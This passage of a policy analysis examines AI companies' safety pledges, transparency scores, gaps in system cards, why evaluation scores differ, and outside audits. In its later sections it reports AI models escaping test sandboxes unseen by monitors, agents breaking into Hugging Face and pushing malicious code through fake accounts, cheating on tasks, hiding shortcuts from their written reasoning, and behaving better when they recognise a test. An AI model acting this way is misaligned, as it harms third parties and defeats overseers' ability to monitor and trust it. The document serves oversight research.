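*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's list has nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese company Sakana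 AI. Canada's copy calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

| Promise | What companies would report | To whom | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Abilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety tests | The public; some risk information to governments and other companies | No monitoring or penalty |
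| Seoul, 2024 | A safety framework and how the company carries it out | The public; more detail to trusted bodies, "as appropriate" | No penalty |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Abilities, limitations, known risks and non-sensitive test findings | The public, partly through a shared repository | No penalty |

### Did the companies keep their word?

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. They searched for evidence in documents the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, but it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off.

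All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could point to an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the US government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft.

Some of these scores are weak evidence of what companies did. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that made no such models automatically received full marks. A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish reports. For example, it could have guarded its model weights well without saying so publicly.

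The scoring also involved a lot of judgement, because the White House text is vague. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. If each had said yes at random 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half, so 76% is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The one-question gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is too small to mean much.

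At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Nearly six months later, three of them had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Developers have done better at publishing safety frameworks. METR (2025) analysed nine new policies in March 2025, the month after the Seoul deadline, and mentioned similar documents from IBM and Samsung. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from 12 companies, including NVIDIA, which was not among the original 16 signatories. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish full frameworks in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Both had signed in Seoul, Z.ai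 under its earlier name, Zhipu.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had said they could support a pause, but only if other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

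These changes seem contrary to the spirit of the Seoul commitments, but their text allows companies to revise their approach if they explain the changes. The new laws may encourage such revisions. SB 53 lets California penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a company that isn't sure it would keep a promise to pause has a reason to remove that promise before it has to act on it.

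The best-known dispute over a late report concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google opened the model to the public in March 2025 and published a short system card in April. The fuller version that Reed, McCaslin and Righetti examined in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* is dated June 27. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had described the March version as an experimental release. In reply to the letter, it said that it was meeting its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including checks by outside testers.

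The Seoul commitments do not settle the argument, because they set no deadline for reporting on a particular model and do not define a release. SB 53 has since closed most of this gap for large developers in California, who must publish their report by the time they make a new model available.

### What a reader can't learn from a system card

A report published on time can still leave out what a reader needs to judge a test. Reed and colleagues compared three system cards from spring 2025 with STREAM, the list of disclosures that McCaslin and colleagues drew up for chemical and biological tests. They chose OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available, so other companies' reports were probably less detailed. In most cases, two analysts scored a test independently and then resolved their differences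 with the third analyst. The companies could comment before publication.

The o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude card and 5 of 19 in the Gemini card. Between them, the three cards at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so each company could have improved its reporting by copying the others. No card gave a sample question, fully described elicitation, or clearly stated which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

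Missing details can change how readers interpret a score. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so readers could see that the new model was somewhat better, but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, but it gives a very different impression from Google's chart.

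OpenAI's card reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice test about virology laboratory work, which suggested that the new model was no better at the task. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Both models had probably reached the ceiling of the easier version. Anyone relying on the card would have missed the improvement, but the card was hardly deceptive, since OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards.

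Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. The Claude card described the subject in general terms, but readers could not tell whether the questions tested memory for facts or the ability to plan. The difference matters because remembering facts that are already in textbooks is much less worrying than being able to plan.

Similar gaps exist outside biology. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) studied 13 companies and found that most ran many evaluations but gave outsiders too little detail to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap would tend to make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test for dangerous knowledge. It could also make a model look safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, because the model may have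 learned the right answers to those particular questions.

### Why developers leave things out

Developers have some good reasons to leave details out of their reports. Publishing test questions carries risks, and a full account of elicitation might teach people how to get dangerous answers from a model or help competitors get more out of theirs. Wang and colleagues add that a company may not be free to reveal what it has shared with a government or another company, and that describing in detail how it protects its model weights could help someone steal them.

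These reasons justify less secrecy than companies practise. At least one company had published an answer to each question that Wang and colleagues asked about protecting model weights, so the others could probably have said more without much danger. In 2024, OpenAI itself had published sample questions with the sensitive parts removed. Reed and colleagues point out that one question reveals far less than a whole test, and that an independent body could vouch for any details of elicitation that a company keeps secret.

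Security is also a weak excuse for not saying in advance which results would count as alarming. Reed and colleagues suggest another explanation, that companies prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than bind themselves to a number. They accept that this can be reasonable while testing methods are immature. But a company could publish a provisional list of worrying results and explain any later changes to it. Without such a list, outsiders can't tell whether the company weighed the evidence or looked for a reason to release the model.

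Some omissions may just result from haste before a launch, such as when a report leaves out a human baseline that is already in a published paper. A checklist would help with that, but not if the company prefers to leave the baseline out.

### Is reporting getting better?

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Changes in method explain part of both the rise and the fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 questions. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies that had never taken part, such as xAI and DeepSeek.

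The decline is only partly due to the new companies. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between 2 and 6 points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Harder questions may account for some of these losses, but in a few cases companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

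A company's score also depends on how much work it puts into reporting. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than those, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, whose information the researchers had to collect. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Much of the index concerns training data, energy use and effects on the economy, so IBM's score doesn't mean that it tests for dangerous abilities better than other companies do.

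The Future of Life Institute's index focuses more on safety. In July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents up to June 3 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic came first, although Wan and colleagues had placed it in a middle group that averaged 36 out of 100. The two indices measure different things, so a regulator using either one to decide which developers to trust would need to know what it measures.

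The grades also reflect the reviewers' own views. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator counted, and the institute published only the averages. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, since its customers add the safety controls they need. Readers who disagree with the grades can still use the published evidence behind them.

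Safety reporting may have improved even while general transparency declined. Reed and colleagues had the overall impression that system cards were becoming more detailed. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. But some of these frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. The timing suggests that the laws led companies to write more, though it is less clear that they produced stronger commitments, since many companies had weakened their pledges to pause.

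Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that the Code increased disclosure, since more open companies may have been more willing to sign. Signatories send their Model Reports, the Code's main product, to the AI Office and publish at most a summary. Outside researchers therefore cannot score the documents that should contain the most detail, which makes the Code harder to judge.

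### What a high score can hide

All of these studies measure what companies disclose, and a complete disclosure can still be false. The false pollution readings that auditors filed in Gujarat could have passed a check for complete forms, and were exposed only when new measurements were taken at the chimneys.

In the invented virus case, the developer published a score of 18 out of 60, but a thorough test would have given 33. STREAM would catch some kinds of misleading report in that case.

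| What the developer did | What STREAM asks | What a scorer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to mention safeguards that caused 15 refusals | Which safeguards were active? | A missing answer |
| Hid a run with search tools that scored 33 | How many runs were there, and what happened under other conditions? | A missing answer, unless the developer lied |
| Relied on an automated marker that rejected correct answers | Did anyone compare the marker with human graders or other automated markers? | A possible weakness, but not the error |
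| Counted 33 and wrote 18 | Nothing that would reveal the lie | Nothing wrong |

A detailed report is still useful because it lets a regulator ask specific questions and gives an outside tester enough information to repeat the test. It also makes lying riskier, since a specific statement such as "we ran the test once, without safeguards" can be checked against logs or an employee's account. A company can defend "the model poses little risk" for years as a matter of opinion. Under SB 53, that difference could decide whether the Attorney General can prove that a company misled the public.

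Comparing reports can also uncover inconsistencies. Versions of SecureBio's virology test appeared in all three system cards that Reed and colleagues studied, and the differences between them showed what each company had left out. But SecureBio had to run a new test to find that o3 had improved on o1, because reading the reports could not have revealed it.

A company can also receive good marks shortly before a serious failure. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI the highest grade for risk assessment, a C+, for its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. The grade was based on evidence up to June 3, 2026. In the weeks that followed, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The grade may have been fair, since it covered the testing of models and not the security of the test environment. But a regulator would have been badly mistaken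 to take it as a sign that OpenAI had its tests under control.

### Results that hurt the developer

Readers who can't check a result can at least ask whether the developer gains from it. A high score on a test of dangerous abilities can lead to delay, extra safeguards and unwelcome attention. Wan and colleagues note that several companies have nevertheless acknowledged that their models needed added protections before the biological risk was low enough for release.

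Anthropic went further in 2026, reporting that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, affecting virtually every major operating system and web browser. It said the model had also written working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50. Publishing such results can hurt a developer. In June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the new model on national security grounds. It isn't clear how much Anthropic's published results contributed to the order.

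But even an alarming result can help the company. A model that finds thousands of software flaws is frightening, but it also impresses customers who want to fix their software and investors who want to back the leading laboratory. A developer therefore has less reason to hide a model's skill at hacking than its skill at making weapons, which has almost no legitimate market.

A developer's admission of an accident is more convincing because it advertises nothing. Anthropic's account of how its models broke into outside systems during tests is one example. But it also matters whether the company disclosed the accident before anyone else could. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in only after the victim had announced the attack.

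## How far an evaluation result depends on who runs it

An outsider who repeats a developer's test will often get a different score, even if both sides are honest. The score depends on how many attempts the tester allows, how much computing time the model gets, which tools and safeguards are on, and sometimes on whether the model recognises the test. A regulator with two conflicting scores has to work out which of these caused the gap before it can accuse anyone of misreporting.

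### One model, two scores

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics on which most rivals scored about 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute that created and runs the test, published its own o3 result of about 10% on April 18, 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. If both runs had used 300 problems, chance could explain a gap of about 6 points, but not 15.

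The two runs differed in several ways. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model spent a lot of computing time on the problems. Epoch tested the public version, which had less computing power behind it. OpenAI said it had tuned that version for speed, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. Epoch also used a newer release of the problem set and probably a different set-up. Although OpenAI promoted the 25%, BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the company's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

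Epoch could only guess how much each difference mattered. When it found a similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini, it listed possible causes but said, "We lack full insight into their methods," in a comment quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch knew the test better than any regulator could. It also had unusually close ties to OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark and commissioned 300 of its problems, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed. Those ties could have made Epoch reluctant to publish a lower score, but it published one.

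Newer models have since overtaken o3. By January 2026 FrontierMath had 350 problems, and Our World in Data was charting scores from Epoch's own runs rather than from developers' announcements. OpenAI still had exclusive access to some of the problems.

On a test for dangerous abilities, a developer in OpenAI's position could truthfully report only the 10% score. The higher o3 score was about two and a half times the lower one, a larger ratio than that between 55% and 30% in the hypothetical virus case. A gap of that size therefore does not prove dishonesty.

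### Attempts, safeguards and refusals

The number of attempts allowed per task can matter more than anything else in a report. Suppose two models each solve 18 of the 60 virus tasks when they get one attempt at each. Model A always solves the same 18, while Model B has a 30% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt. If a task counts as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, then with two attempts Model A's expected score stays at 18 and Model B's rises to about 31.

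| Attempts at each task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% |
| 10 | 30% | 97% |

An attacker who can recognise a working answer can keep trying until the model gives one, so Model B is far more dangerous to have in circulation. A single score of 30% does not show this difference. Real models fall somewhere between the two.

Safeguards can change a model's score even on harmless tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two forms of one model that the company released in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity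 safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic assessed the overall level of risk using Mythos, so an outsider who has only Fable can't repeat those tests. The outsider may not even know which model is answering. When Fable 5 returned to the market in July after an export ban, users complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's own staff could have seen the reason at once. paddo reports that an outside benchmarking group found that the model had not changed, but that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8.

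Two testers can also get different figures from the same runs, depending on whether they count refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether models could escape simulated sandboxes, or isolated environments, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and across all runs it succeeded about 16% of the time (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% is more useful for judging ability, and the 16% for judging how often this version would escape undetected when told to. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so neither figure describes the product that customers use.

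### Twenty-seven private variants

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several variants there privately and withdraw the scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, luck alone would have put the best score about two standard deviations too high, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier five-run example. The variants presumably differed in quality, so part of the gain was probably real.

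Some companies also had much more data from Chatbot Arena than others. Even limited extra data from the site could raise results on a related test, ArenaHard, by up to 112% in relative terms, for example from 20% to about 42%. Training on such data teaches a model to produce answers that the site's voters prefer, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* concluded that this improved models' rankings more than their general quality.

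On a test of dangerous abilities, the equivalent would be to report only the lowest score. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice are no longer allowed to do that, but the Code's rule does not normally cover popularity rankings.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately built this ability into their cars, but in AI models it has improved along with general capability. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways it could distort a result. A model might underperform on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or it might act safer and more cooperative than it is.

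The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model writes that it may be in a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn, who works at the evaluation company Apollo Research, put the rate at 1% to 2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for a later experimental model. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3. The classifiers separated test prompts from real ones and correctly labelled existing safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that those evaluations already looked artificial to the model. This doesn't show that Llama behaved differently in tests.

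Chinese AI models' awareness of being tested rose quickly in 2026. In June, the laboratory Neo Research found that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could tell when they were being tested, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the rate of such awareness in Chinese models had been close to zero a few months earlier.

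By December, AISI had found that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. Anthropic's own figure for the same model was 43%. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic counted something narrower. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. The 43% is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, meaning that the model's awareness of the test appeared to shape a concrete choice. For earlier Anthropic models, the share was between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

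An evaluation result may depend on how much the tester makes the task look like a test. In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported giving models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added sentence said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A tester who included the sentence would therefore have reported a much lower cheating rate for Fable 5.2 than one who left it out. The work took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

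Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. Hobbhahn found that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness, and less when researchers increased it. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and the wrong explanation lowered its score. For example, a model that thinks the tester wants persistence might push past a warning that it would obey in real use.

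The two findings are compatible if models' behavior shifts toward what the tester seems to want. In that case, a regulator can't correct a score by adding a fixed number of points, because even the direction of the error may vary from test to test. Hsu and Arnesen's result is convenient for their employer, OpenAI, since it implies that OpenAI's agents behave better with customers than in tests. Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison because they don't have the records of real use.

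AISI and Anthropic faced the same uncertainty after Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations during an AISI hacking test in July 2026. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both later found it the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The cause could have been better training, which would suggest that the newer models are safer, or greater awareness of the test, which would suggest that they might not behave as well outside it.

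Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In simulated repeats of the incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were not real, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would hurt real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test.

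### How Google's own evidence got worse

Testers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, to learn why it did something. This evidence can become less reliable even when no one intends to mislead. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model learned to write less about its shortcuts.

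Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its actual solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the model took 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks at the start, it would have mentioned about 89 of them. If the shortcuts themselves also increased by 26%, it would take 126 at the end and mention about 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a 10% fall.

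In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty was probably the cause. The run was small, Google did not use it for any product, and the company disclosed the problem itself. But an outsider who had every transcript from that run and no information about the training could have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

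Written reasoning is becoming less informative for other reasons. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the AISI report published on December 2, found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model in the comparison managed only 6-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

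OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the problem will grow as models become more intelligent. Testers may also discover it late. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unusually strong ability to control its written reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the test for that ability did not exist yet.

### What a checkable report contains

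A report needs enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test with the developer's settings and then try others. SB 53 does not require that much detail, and the system cards discussed in the previous section did not contain it.

| What the developer should provide | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the tasks, and which ones it used | A newer problem set may explain part of the gap, as with o3 |
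| The exact version of the model, its safeguards and any filter that passes tasks to another model | The outsider tests Fable and the developer tested Mythos |
| Prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget | A score of 30% could be 83% with five attempts |
| The result of every run on every task, with refusals marked | Readers can't tell 45% of attempts from 16% of runs |
| Full transcripts, including actions, code and tool use | Cheating or a broken task goes unnoticed |
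| Every test it ran, with a reason for leaving any out | The published score may be the best of 27 |
| Any evidence of how awareness of the test changed the result | Good behaviour may not carry over to real use |

Individual results matter because one average is hard to check. If an outsider repeated the virus test once with the same 60 tasks and settings, chance alone could move the score up to about 16 points from the developer's 30%, so even a score of 45% would not show that the developer's figure was wrong. If both sides ran each task ten times, a gap of more than about 5 points would need an explanation other than chance.

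Detecting rare behaviour also requires many runs. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester who ran the test five times would have had a 31% chance of seeing none of these actions.

Transcripts can show that a score is misleading. AISI once accidentally made a hacking test impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. A reader who saw only the failures might have taken them for a sign of weakness. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests, but treats the resulting counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases.

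The transcripts must include both the model's actions and its explanations of them. When peralice first checked the runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations looked so honest that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's code differed from those in its explanations.

For a test about dangerous viruses, only a regulator or an auditor bound by confidentiality should receive the full details, including the questions. The public could still see the task version, the settings, the number of runs and the list of omitted tests.

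Even a complete record is of limited use if the model is no longer available. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that many models had disappeared from Chatbot Arena without notice to their developers. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted documents for five years, but not the models themselves. An investigator could recheck an old score only if the developer had kept the exact version tested, along with the filters and tools used with it at the time.

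## Checks by outside auditors and government testers

A regulator that doubts a developer's report can spend an afternoon rereading it or put a team inside the company for months. Stronger checks cost more and usually need more cooperation from the developer. In most places the developer can refuse to cooperate, but the European Commission can demand access to a model, and Illinois has passed a law requiring large developers to hire outside auditors every year.

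### Six checks, from weakest to strongest

In the hypothetical virus case, the developer reported 18 successes out of 60, when a thorough test would have found 33. The developer may have lied about the count, hidden a run with search tools that scored 33, trusted a faulty automated grader, or failed to mention that the model refused 15 tasks.

| Check | What it would probably catch | What it could miss |
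|---|---|---|
| Read the report for gaps and contradictions | The missing information about refusals | The lie, the hidden run and the faulty marker |
| Demand the underlying records | The lie and the refusals, and the marker's errors if someone re-marks the answers | A run that the developer leaves out of the records |
| Interview staff | The hidden run, or pressure to report a low score | Errors that nobody at the company noticed |
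| Rerun the developer's test | The lie, the refusals and, with independent marking, the marker's errors | The hidden run |
| Run new tests with deep access | A score that is too low for any of the four reasons | The reason it was too low, and a model that behaves differently in tests |
| Stay inside the company | Extra runs, late changes and accidents as they happen | Anything outside the agreed scope |

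A regulator can read every report without anyone's permission, but reading them won't catch a developer that lies consistently. The original test records would expose a false count, but only if the developer hands them over. An AI model can now write 60 plausible transcripts in minutes, so even a full set of logs could be fabricated. Records of computing use could reveal a large test that the developer left out, though a 60-question test would use too little computing to be noticeable.

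An engineer who remembers the run with search tools could briefly mention it in an interview. Interviews work best when the auditor chooses whom to talk to and the company isn't listening.

If the developer lied about the count, a rerun with the same settings would score near 33, and the gap of 25 percentage points would be too large to explain by chance. But if the developer hid the run with search tools, a rerun without those tools would score about 18 again and seem to confirm the report.

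To find out what the model can really do, the regulator needs new tests, with better prompts, search tools and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. It would still need records or interviews to tell a lie from a mistake. New tests can also find problems that no report mentions. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

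The main argument for keeping evaluators inside the company is that they can test a model while it is being developed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, which supports the argument. However, evaluators who spend months among the developer's staff may start to share the staff's view of what is normal.

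### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues rank whole audits rather than single checks. They define a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information.

The four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, the best existing practice in January 2026, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. The auditor assumes even less at AAL-3 and AAL-4, and at AAL-4 it can rule out significant deception by the company.

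In the invented case, an AAL-1 auditor could probably discover that the developer's prompts were weak. It would have more trouble detecting that a developer had supplied a weaker model for the audit than the one it planned to release. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits of frontier AI start at AAL-1 and that the leading companies soon move up to AAL-2. Neither level can rule out fraud by a determined developer, so a regulator that relies on either still needs whistleblowers and penalties.

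An audit can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS had no such rule.

Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which became embedded assessors later in the year. They know the work well, and their organisations would benefit if more companies needed audits.

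### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers used outside testers long before they let them work on site. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and outside teams tested GPT-5 for abilities such as hacking and planning laboratory work. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning.

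After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), they can use nearly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's conclusions, as Boero noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions.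 Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. But readers can't repeat METR's reasoning, and METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so they have to put a lot of trust in its judgement.

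A regulator could learn more than the public if it received the unredacted version. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing this in some cases and giving everyone else a redacted summary.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month after Anthropic, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The programme also has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

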